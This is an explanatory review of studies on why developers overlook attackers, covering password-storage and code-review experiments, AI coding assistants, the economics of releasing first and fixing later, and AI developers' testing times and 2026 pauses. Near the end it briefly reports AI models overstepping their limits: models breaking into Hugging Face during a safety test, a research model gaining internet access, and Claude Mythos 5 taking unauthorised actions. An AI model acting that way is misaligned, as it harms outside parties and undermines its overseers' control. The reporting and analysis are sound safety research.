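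The freelancers did only slightly better than the students. Excluding one freelancer who guessed the job was a study, 13 of the 21 who were told about security stored the passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't told. Believing the work was real didn't make most of them think of an attacker.

In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) later ran the task with freelancers again, this time telling them it was research. The results were very similar, and the researchers concluded that the fake company had made no large difference.

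| Participants | Believed the job was real | Secure when not told | Secure when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students (Naiakshina and colleagues, 2018) | No | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers (Naiakshina and colleagues, 2019) | Yes | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| 43 freelancers (Danilova and colleagues, 2020) | No | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

Low pay was another possible explanation, since poorly paid freelancers may work less carefully. The 2019 researchers therefore offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, though they eventually paid everyone €200. Among those not told about security, 1 of the 11 offered €100 stored the passwords securely, compared with 3 of the 10 offered €200. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but groups this small can reveal only very large effects, and the researchers advise against ruling pay out.

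Pay had more effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200, a statistically significant difference. When the offer didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted it at €100. Freelancers turned the work down for many reasons, including unfamiliar tools and lack of time, so the security requirement may not explain the whole gap. But Naiakshina and colleagues take it as a sign that developers expect to charge for security, and one freelancer asked for another €20 to add it.

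The fake company also asked 18 freelancers whose submissions left passwords unprotected to store them securely, and twelve then did so. The freelancers took a median of just over three hours to respond. One called the request "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, but used an outdated method.

Asking for security got developers to try, but some didn't know how to provide it. Eight freelancers ended up using Base64, which only rewrites text in other characters and is easy for anyone to reverse. One of them called it "very tough to decrypt". Of the 17 first submissions that counted as secure, only seven scored six points on the researchers' seven-point scale, and none scored seven.

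Students and freelancers may be less careful than staff who will have to maintain what they write. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes a further study of 36 company developers, who submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students did. Absolute rates from student experiments are therefore probably too pessimistic for industry. A reminder still made a significant difference to the company developers. They knew they were taking part in research because it wasn't realistic to hire company staff for such a small task under a pretext, as *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) explains.

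Naiakshina and colleagues also argue that the version without a reminder is closer to ordinary work, because clients with no technical background ask for a working sign-up page and rarely ask for security.

### Finding flaws in someone else's code

Most companies use code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the product. This gives the team another chance to notice a danger, but the reviewer may miss it for the same reason the programmer did. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which many developers overlooked a common and easily detected flaw, and a good share of them found it once the researchers told them there was a flaw.

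That experiment told participants there was something to find, which doesn't happen in a real review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tried a weaker hint. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code for a sign-up function with two planted flaws. The code wrote users' unprotected passwords to an error log, and it hashed passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered broken.

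The researchers randomly gave reviewers one of four sets of instructions. Some got no special instructions, and others read that the researchers were interested in security issues. The rest also received a security checklist, either a realistic one with 22 items or a short one with seven items, all relevant to the code they were reviewing.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated hash |
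|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but its own count is 28 out of 41.

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure compares odds, meaning the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. The percentage of reviewers who found the outdated hash roughly tripled with the instruction. The percentage who found the logged passwords rose about fifteenfold, but that multiple is imprecise because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found that flaw. That reviewer worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

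Many of the others had been looking for something else when they read the code. One said they had concentrated on its structure and readability. Three who missed the outdated hash said finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

The checklists brought no significant benefit, which is surprising because both contained items that pointed to the planted flaws. The groups were too small to exclude a modest benefit, especially from the tailored list. Reviewers who already knew they were looking for security problems may not have needed a checklist, and about half of them missed the logged passwords with or without one. Braz and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Smarjov, who found that outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers hadn't followed a checklist while writing the code.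 This is a correlation, so the checklist may not explain the difference.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the online task did not finish it. Those who finished were probably more conscientious than average, so an ordinary reviewer might do worse.

Some developers may not see why their code needs a security review. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) examined why developers stored passwords the way they did, and found that they thought they were following best practice even though their methods weren't secure. So a team that writes an abuse case still needs someone who can tell whether the code prevents the abuse.

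### Testing that software works, with and without a deadline

Testers have a related tendency to check that a program does what its specification promises rather than look for ways to make it fail. Someone testing a booking form, for example, might enter ten valid dates and never try 31 February. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) studied this tendency, which they called positive test bias, in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*.

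Overcoming this bias wouldn't make someone an adversarial tester. A tester who tries entering 31 February is thinking about customers who make mistakes, not attackers. But a tester who never looks for ordinary failures seems even less likely to ask how a stranger could get at someone else's booking.

In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing*, Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) examined whether time pressure makes the bias worse. If it did, commercial deadlines would directly contribute to abuse going untested. They asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a specification and put some of them under time pressure. The students designed significantly more tests that followed the specification than tests that went against it, and time pressure made no detectable difference to this.

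This null result is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm, because the sample was small and the outcome was the mix of tests. A tester with half the time might design the same mix but half as many tests, and so try fewer unusual inputs. When Salman and other colleagues later interviewed 12 professional testers, time pressure came up as a reason for sticking to the specification, and experience as something that helped testers go beyond it. The testers may be right about their own jobs, where deadlines last for months and missing them has consequences, but interviews can only show what people believe caused their behaviour.

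The password experiments also suggest that people can neglect security even when they have plenty of time. The 40 students had eight hours and used about five on average. The freelancers had no set deadline. In both groups, most people who weren't reminded about security finished only the visible part of the job.

### Whether training helps

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether security courses teach developers to think of attackers. Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant link between how many security courses their students had taken, which ranged from none to four, and whether they stored passwords securely. They note that Acar and colleagues had found such a link among users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Neither study assigned people to courses at random, and a sample of 40 students could easily miss a moderate benefit.

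Knowledge did seem to matter once people were prompted to think about security. In the code review experiment, among reviewers told to look for security issues, those who caught the outdated hash mostly said they recognised it from previous knowledge, and those who missed it mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The uninstructed reviewers also named lack of knowledge as their main reason for missing it. A course might therefore improve what developers do after a reminder without making them much more likely to think of attackers unprompted, though none of these studies tested the two effects separately.

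Developers may learn from failing a hidden security test. When the researchers explained the deception after the student experiment, most participants said they had learned a lot and would think more about security in future, even unasked. Nobody checked whether they did, and people who have just found out that they failed such a test have good reason to promise to do better.

In an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, described by Naiakshina and colleagues, 73% of those whose programming tools gave them a security warning with advice improved their insecure code. The warning appeared as they were making the mistake, so they didn't have to remember a lesson from months earlier. But a tool can warn only about mistakes its makers anticipated. It might flag an outdated hash in any product, but it wouldn't include a rule that a particular shop's chatbot must never reveal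 an address.

Another person may be better at raising problems specific to a product. Weir and colleagues, cited by Braz and colleagues, interviewed 12 industry experts on mobile app security. Many of the techniques the experts considered most effective for finding security problems involved one person questioning another, including code review, pair programming and hiring people to attack the system. This is expert opinion, but it fits the experiments, in which a question from outside helped developers more than most aspects of their background did.

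### When an AI assistant helps write the code

An AI assistant might fix the problem, because it was trained on far more security advice than most programmers have read. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 21 students and then with 80 freelancers, who knew they were taking part in a study. They randomly divided the freelancers into four groups of 20. They told one group to store passwords securely, one to use an AI tool of their choice and one to do both, and gave the fourth neither instruction. Anyone could use AI, whether or not they were told to.

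The table shows how many freelancers in each group hashed the passwords in their first submission. The earlier studies used the same lenient standard.

| | No instruction about AI | Told to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about security | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Told to store passwords securely | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Freelancers in 2024 who weren't reminded about security did no better than those hired by the fake company five years earlier. Of the 22 who used AI and had no instruction about security, only three stored the passwords securely in their first submission. The AI tools could have helped, but the freelancers mostly asked for working code.

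Sometimes the tool's answer mentioned security and the developer ignored it. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the answer recommended a secure hashing method among several suggestions for making the code work. The student adopted everything except the hashing. They later said that they had been unaware of security, and that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company.

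AI seemed to help freelancers who knew they had to store passwords securely. Among those told both to do this and to use AI, all 13 who used AI hashed the passwords, compared with one of the seven who didn't. Yardim and colleagues found that the AI users in this group scored significantly higher. But the freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and someone who overlooks one instruction may also overlook the other, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

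The freelancers did the work between February and June 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. More importantly, coding agents can now carry out a whole task from a short description. In the experiment, a person decided what to ask and what to copy, but an agent makes many of those choices itself. Today's agents might well hash passwords unasked, since the practice is among the most widely documented in web security. They could still miss a danger that depends on how a particular company's systems interact, because no textbook describes it. Testing this would require giving agents realistic features to build, with and without a mention of attackers, and then attacking the results.

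### From a small task to a product launch

Each participant in these experiments worked alone for a few hours or days on a single function, whereas a developer at a company launching a product has colleagues, security staff and perhaps a launch review, any of which could catch what the developer missed. But everyone in a larger organisation also has more people to leave security to, and some of the reviewers in the experiments assumed that a security assessment would happen elsewhere even though they were working alone.

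The dangers in these experiments were also familiar. Experts agree on how to store a password, so a developer only has to remember to do it. A team adding an AI feature has to imagine what a stranger might want from a new feature, which is probably harder. Company developers did better than students at the familiar task, but this doesn't show that they would be better at inventing abuse cases.

None of the password or code review studies measured adversarial testing. Participants wrote or read code, and nobody had to attack a running product. It seems reasonable to infer that a developer who doesn't protect a password unasked won't attack the sign-up page unasked either.

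The direction of the effect is much more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentages are. Students, freelancers and company developers all did better when someone asked for security, whether or not they believed the job was real. But a manager shouldn't conclude that 20% of a company's developers will think of attackers unprompted, or that a single sentence in a task description will raise the figure to 60%.

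The experiments suggest that capable developers can overlook attackers even without a deadline, which could explain launches where nobody foresaw the abuse. The Instagram takeovers, for example, depended on a stranger giving the assistant a new email address. Developers who had been asked to help locked-out owners could have built and tested the assistant without considering that a stranger might use it. The experiments show that such an oversight would be ordinary, but they don't show that it happened at Meta.

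These experiments provide little evidence about warnings that managers overrule. In every experiment, the person requesting security wanted it, and no participant had to persuade a manager to delay a release. At X, safety staff had already warned about the danger of Grok's image tools, so the company would have learned nothing new from a reminder to think about abuse.

Commercial pressure could still affect whether anyone gives the reminder. Developers in these studies mostly delivered what the task description asked for, and in a company, managers with targets and launch dates often decide what that description includes. Adding a sentence about attackers takes almost no time, but the freelancers needed a median of about three hours to act on one, even for a single function with a well-known solution.

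## The economics of releasing first and fixing later

A company that knows about a danger may still decide that looking for weaknesses costs more than it saves. Since the early 2000s, economists and security researchers have been explaining why that decision can be profitable even when it leaves everyone else worse off. They argue that early release brings in revenue, other people bear much of the harm, buyers can't see how secure a product is, and repairs after release are cheap. They were writing about ordinary software, and some of these premises fit AI features better than others.

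### Early release brings revenue

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) starts with products that become more valuable as more people use them. In the 1990s, people wanted the computer that ran the most programs, and programmers wrote for the computer that had the most users. Switching to a different computer was also expensive. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so entering early is profitable. Anderson sums up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets. Strong security can even hurt a young product, because it makes work harder for the outside programmers the product needs to attract.

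The argument for releasing first depends on customers being hard to win back, which isn't true of every AI feature. Someone locked out of Instagram can't use a rival's assistant to recover the account, so Meta would probably have lost little revenue by launching its own a month later. A general chatbot such as Grok does compete for users, and xAI had engagement targets. But people can try several chatbots in an afternoon, so an early lead is worth less than it was when switching meant replacing a computer.

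### Other people bear much of the harm

Anderson's best example is how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the US, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries' banks may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits Anderson's general rule that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system aren't the ones who suffer if it fails.

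Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Information Security Economics* describes a comparison between connecting an insecure PC to the internet and polluting the air by burning coal, since in both cases the person responsible doesn't bear the full cost. Many victims of AI features are outsiders too. The people whose photos Grok edited hadn't bought anything from xAI, and some may never have used Grok.

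Some of the harm does come back to the company. Lawsuits and fines over Grok's images, for example, could be expensive for SpaceX and X. Companies also run most AI features on their own computers, and *Patching the Cloud* points out that a seller of software hosted this way bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. But that share may not include the harm to a stranger when a fake nude of them circulates.

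Legal liability could make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies should be liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

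### Buyers can't see security

Suppose a used car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson takes this example from the economist George Akerlof and applies it to security products. It also applies to AI features. A company that spends a month attacking its own chatbot can't easily charge more for it, because it looks just like a competitor's untested one.

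Independent evaluations could help buyers tell secure products from insecure ones, if buyers could trust them. Anderson doubted that they could, because under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. Sellers can therefore shop around for whoever asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and had not found the scheme satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are more likely to involve failures, though, so they don't show how the scheme performs in general.

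Amodei is more hopeful about practices that outsiders can see. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of their own company's influence, but it is plausible for practices a company can advertise. This pressure is less likely to encourage routine tests, such as checking who can receive a password reset link, because candidates won't hear about them.

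### Patches are cheap

If a car has a faulty brake, the maker has to repair every car, but a software company can write a patch once and send it to a million customers for little more than it costs to send it to one. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modeled this difference in *Sell First, Fix Later* and found that a software company has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it later, and that this incentive grows with the size of the market.

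In the same model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers benefit from having a product sooner, even an imperfect one. In Arora and colleagues' 2003 version, which adds a rival, the company whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company also spends more on patches. By this reasoning, competition leads to earlier and buggier releases, but customers may still be better off.

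The case for releasing first and fixing later is much weaker for abuse than for ordinary bugs. The people in Grok's edited photos gained nothing from the feature's early release, and a patch can't undo harm already done.

Another well-known problem with patches is that people don't install them. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers that still lacked it. AI features mostly avoid this problem because a company that runs the feature on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, which makes releasing first more tempting. But nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection, so a company that plans to patch it later may not be able to.

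### A worked example

A small calculation with invented figures shows how these premises combine. A company is deciding how many weeks to spend attacking a new feature before releasing it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Cost of each week of testing, including revenue lost by waiting | $1 million |
| *D* | Total harm from an attack, to everyone | $50 million |
| *p* | Chance of an attack if nobody tests | 40% |
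| *k* | How quickly testing reduces that chance | 0.5 a week |
| *s* | Share of the harm that the company itself bears | Varies |
| *T* | Weeks of testing | For the company to choose |

After *T* weeks, the chance of an attack is *p*·e^(−*kT*). With *k* at 0.5, each week removes about 39% of whatever chance remains, so the first week helps most and later weeks help less and less. The company's expected cost is what it spends on testing plus its share of the expected harm:

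*rT* + *sDp*·e^(−*kT*)

Testing longer raises the first part and lowers the second. At any moment, further testing reduces the company's expected losses at a rate of *ksDp*·e^(−*kT*) a week. The company should carry on while that saving is greater than *r* and stop when the two are equal. Solving for *T* gives the best stopping point:

*T** = (1/*k*)·ln(*sDpk*/*r*)

If the company bears all the harm, *sDpk*/*r* is 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and the company tests for 4.6 weeks. If it bears a tenth of the harm, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the company doesn't test. It doesn't test at any smaller share either, because the formula gives a negative number.

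| Company's share of the harm | Weeks of testing | Chance of an attack after release | Expected cost to everyone, including testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | 4% | $6.6 million |
| 50% | 3.2 | 8% | $7.2 million |
| 25% | 1.8 | 16% | $9.8 million |
| 10% | 0 | 40% | $20 million |

Skipping testing makes financial sense for the company. A full week of testing would cost $1 million and reduce the company's $2 million expected loss by only about $790,000. The remaining $18 million in expected losses falls on other people.

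In the example, a company that bears half the harm behaves almost as well as one that bears all of it. Most of the damage occurs when the company bears only a small share. If the example is realistic, a law could get most of the benefit without making companies pay for all the harm.

Commercial pressure raises *r*, the cost of each week of delay. Doubling *r* has the same effect on testing time as halving the company's share of the harm. But a company that bears all the harm would not give up testing altogether until each week of delay cost $10 million. In this example, pressure to launch does most of its damage when others bear the harm.

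If better tools double *k*, the speed of testing, a company that bears all the harm should test for 3 weeks instead of 4.6, and the remaining chance of an attack falls from 4% to 2%. A shorter testing period therefore doesn't by itself show that a company has become careless. Faster testing would also lead the company that bears a tenth of the harm to test for about five days.

The Instagram takeovers are harder to explain economically, because two people could have found that flaw in minutes. If *k* is 10, half a week of testing finds nearly everything, and the company that bears a tenth of the harm should still test for about two days. Incentives that can explain cutting testing from five weeks to one don't easily explain skipping an hour of it.

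One possible explanation is that the formula counts the weeks spent finding flaws but not the time needed to fix them. Microsoft, for example, took months to redesign Recall. A team with a launch date might avoid even a ten-minute test because it could reveal flaws that take five months to fix.

The formula also assumes that the company knows *p*. Developers who never think of an attacker behave as though *p* were zero, which makes the best amount of testing zero, however much of the harm the company would bear. Heavier fines wouldn't change that until somebody told the developers about the danger. Another assumption is that the company fixes what its testers find, which doesn't always happen.

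Testing may not follow such a tidy curve either. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug, while a defender who tests for ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it after a year at 10%, though the paper's own figures give about 1%. For an AI feature like that program, *k* would be tiny and testing would hardly be worth the money for anyone. The Gray Swan competition, where attackers kept finding successful wordings, partly supports the comparison. Anderson suggests some solutions, such as a single fix that removes many bugs at once. Preventing a chatbot from opening other customers' orders would be a fix of that kind.

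The example leaves out several other things:

- A company that spots an attack quickly can limit *D*, which makes it safer to release early.
- A small company may go bankrupt before it can pay for a large harm, so its share shrinks as the harm grows.
- Some of the revenue lost by waiting goes to a rival, so it isn't a loss to society, and the best amount of testing for everyone is longer than 4.6 weeks.
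- A dollar figure for *D* hides who gets hurt, and how badly.

### What a flaw costs in share value

Nobody can observe *s* directly, but share prices give a rough idea of whether investors expect a company to pay for its flaws. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007) found that companies selling ordinary software lost about 0.6% of their market value on average when someone reported a vulnerability in their product. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe and when the company had no patch ready. Small companies and those in competitive markets also lost more.

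For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million, which would pay for years of testing in the worked example. Software companies therefore do not entirely escape the consequences of insecurity. The finding about competitive markets also suggests that rivals are not always bad for security, since a rival that makes a company hurry also gives its customers an alternative after a failure.

The 0.6% figure is an average across many announcements, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. A single company's shares often move by more than that in a day for no clear reason, and a product manager might never connect a small drop with a test that the team skipped a year earlier. The study also predates today's AI features by more than a decade, and the flaws it covered mostly threatened a company's own customers. Investors may care less when a flaw harms people who are not customers.

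### Shortcuts inside the company

Testing can benefit a company without benefiting the people who do the work. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Austin (2001) modelled developers who care about quality but worry that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. When they run late, they can say so or take a shortcut that their manager won't notice.

INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of Austin's real examples, in which a team installing software in a new factory fell behind schedule. The team took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but only after its own role had become less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have. An abuse test is even easier to skip quietly, because an attack may never come.

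In the model from *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021), two developers work for the same manager. Each has a chance *q* of getting an unrealistic deadline, and neither knows whether the other has one. A developer who admits to being late while the other appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, *C*. If either takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty, *Q*, because poor software damages the company's reputation.

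Suppose a late developer expects the other to be honest. Admitting the delay hurts only if the other's deadline was realistic, so the average loss is (1 − *q*)*C*, where *q* is the share of deadlines that are unrealistic. A developer who takes a shortcut loses *Q*. Honesty is therefore the better choice once *q* reaches 1 − *Q*/*C*, which is one half if *C* is 4 and *Q* is 2.

This leads to Austin's odd conclusion that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting *more* impossible deadlines, because developers don't look bad for admitting they are late when everyone else is late too. But this requires some trust, since if each developer expects the other to cut corners, both still will. Austin assumes that they will settle on the outcome that is better for both.

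Basten and colleagues tested the prediction on students in Germany, using penalties that put the threshold at one half. In one experiment, 48 students simply chose between honesty and a shortcut. In the other, 124 students did small web programming tasks. The last column of the table is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Late students who admitted it | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
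|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues conclude that quality is higher when deadlines are more likely to be unrealistic. Late students did become more honest as that likelihood rose, but many more students were late. In the programming experiment, shortcuts were most common when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic. The evidence for greater honesty was also weaker in that experiment, with no significant trend when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of individual decisions. They add that the model probably suits traditional projects better than teams whose members talk to each other constantly.

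In Austin's account, people skip work and hide it when admitting a delay would hurt them more than the shortcut does. Judging teams on how quickly they launch, as Meta reportedly did, makes admitting a delay more damaging. Austin suggests keeping two dates, a realistic one for planning and an ambitious one that few people are expected to meet. A company could also make it normal to ask for another week. No one has measured how either idea affects adversarial testing.

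### Testing times at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models are a good test of the theory, because they compete intensely and other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. However, they test their models, not the features other companies build on them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both claims could be true, as the worked example suggests, but cutting ten weeks to one without accepting more risk would require tests that work ten times as fast. OpenAI's results with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, make large gains from automation plausible, but they came more than a year after the report and don't show what OpenAI's tools could do in 2025.

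In the same month, OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that this could include a model with what OpenAI called "critical risk", if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic also dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities got too far ahead of its safety research. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

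These are unusually clear statements that rivals affect how careful a company is willing to be. They aren't necessarily admissions of recklessness, because holding back a dangerous tool protects fewer people if a similar one is already available elsewhere. But every company can reason this way about the others.

Outside testers were also short of time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Anderson had made a similar complaint about letting sellers choose their evaluators. Axios didn't say how many testers had lost time, so it's unclear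 how widespread the problem was.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies tested for longer in the second half of 2026, even though a simple version of the theory would predict that testing times keep shrinking as competition grows.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the same month, it scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily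 Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Of the pauses, this one is the most relevant to AI features, because the company gave up launches to do this work.

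In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay is substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

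Most of these steps followed safety incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July, and that Anthropic's summer pause came after two incidents, one of which involved its model Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions. This fits the worked example quite well. A company that has just seen its model attack someone will raise its estimate of *p*, which lengthens the best testing time even if incentives haven't changed. Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay, which makes it better evidence that a company will sometimes give up a lead without being forced to.

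How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate measures the benefit to the world, though, and the loss to Anthropic could be much larger.

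A pause does not always mean more testing. OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations as well as training because the company needed to secure the environment where both ran.

OpenAI's new reviews may last longer than any pause. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Under the company's earlier *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommended safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders could reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw their decision. The value of the new reviews will depend on whether reviewers can hold back a model that the leaders want to launch. OpenAI has also begun letting four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This could ease the shortage of time and access that testers described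 in July. Both changes date from the autumn, and nobody has yet measured their effect.

Both companies now want rules that would also apply to their rivals. Amodei proposes legislation on testing, audits and the pace of development. OpenAI published its own proposal for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Large companies sometimes ask for rules that would burden smaller competitors more than themselves, so the proposals aren't purely a sign of concern. But they also make economic sense, because if every company waits six weeks for testing, none of them loses its place.

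A shop or bank that adds a chatbot to its website has no embedded assessors, and hardly anyone chooses to work there because of how it tested the chatbot. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies like these rather than through the companies that build the models. How long these companies test, if they think of testing at all, still depends largely on the cost of waiting and the share of the harm they expect to bear.

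## Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command and in the laboratory

If developers protect software mainly when someone asks them to, a company could schedule those requests, which is roughly what threat modelling sessions do. The best evidence that these sessions change anything outside a classroom comes from New York's city government. That evidence and the laboratory studies of STRIDE both concern ordinary computer systems, and researchers have only recently begun to try threat modelling on AI features.

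### Two hours of threat modelling in New York

*The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling in 2017 to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, 37% of its staff. Cyber Command defends the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. The 25 participants had an average of nearly 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had applied a threat modelling method before.

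They learned Center of Gravity, a method from 19th-century military strategy. The analyst states an objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that all the others depend on. The analyst then writes down what that asset does, what it needs in order to do it, and what could stop each of those things from working. Finally, the analyst asks who or what could exploit each weakness and plans a defence. For the imaginary shop's chatbot, the centre of gravity might be its connection to the order system, and one weakness would be that the chatbot can open anybody's order.

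Participants first had a one-hour group lesson, where they practised on the Galactic Empire from Star Wars and a fictional online shop. Each then applied the method to their own job in an individual session with an interviewer, and these sessions averaged 37 minutes. Together, the participants proposed 147 defences. They said a third of these were new and about another third would improve something the agency already had. Two senior leaders reviewed the 25 anonymised plans and judged that 24 would deal with the threats described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out.

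After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work, and 21 had put at least one of their defences in place. Four of the five who hadn't adopted it said they were too busy with urgent tasks.

The researchers then measured three of the new defences over 120 days.

| Proposed defence | What the agency did | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | Turned it on for 80 accounts | Stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts |
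| More monitoring | Put sensors on 1,331 computers that it had not been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 194 of them rated critical or high severity |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Ran a 24-hour trial with 17 researchers | Found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the agency fixed |

Stevens and colleagues counted a result only if it came from a defence that a participant had proposed using the method and that the agency had installed where it had a blind spot. For example, attackers abroad tried to get into seven privileged accounts. Five attempts failed at the second login step, which didn't exist there before the study. The researchers excluded the other two because an ordinary password lockout stopped them.

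This is strong evidence that the defences produced the results. The evidence that threat modelling led to the defences is weaker, because the study had no control group to show what the agency would have done without the training. Two-factor authentication is standard advice, so the agency might have adopted it anyway. Halfway through the study, the new Cyber Command also absorbed the division where the participants worked, and a new agency may find it easier to get things done. However, staff began carrying out their plans within a week of writing them, which suggests that the training contributed.

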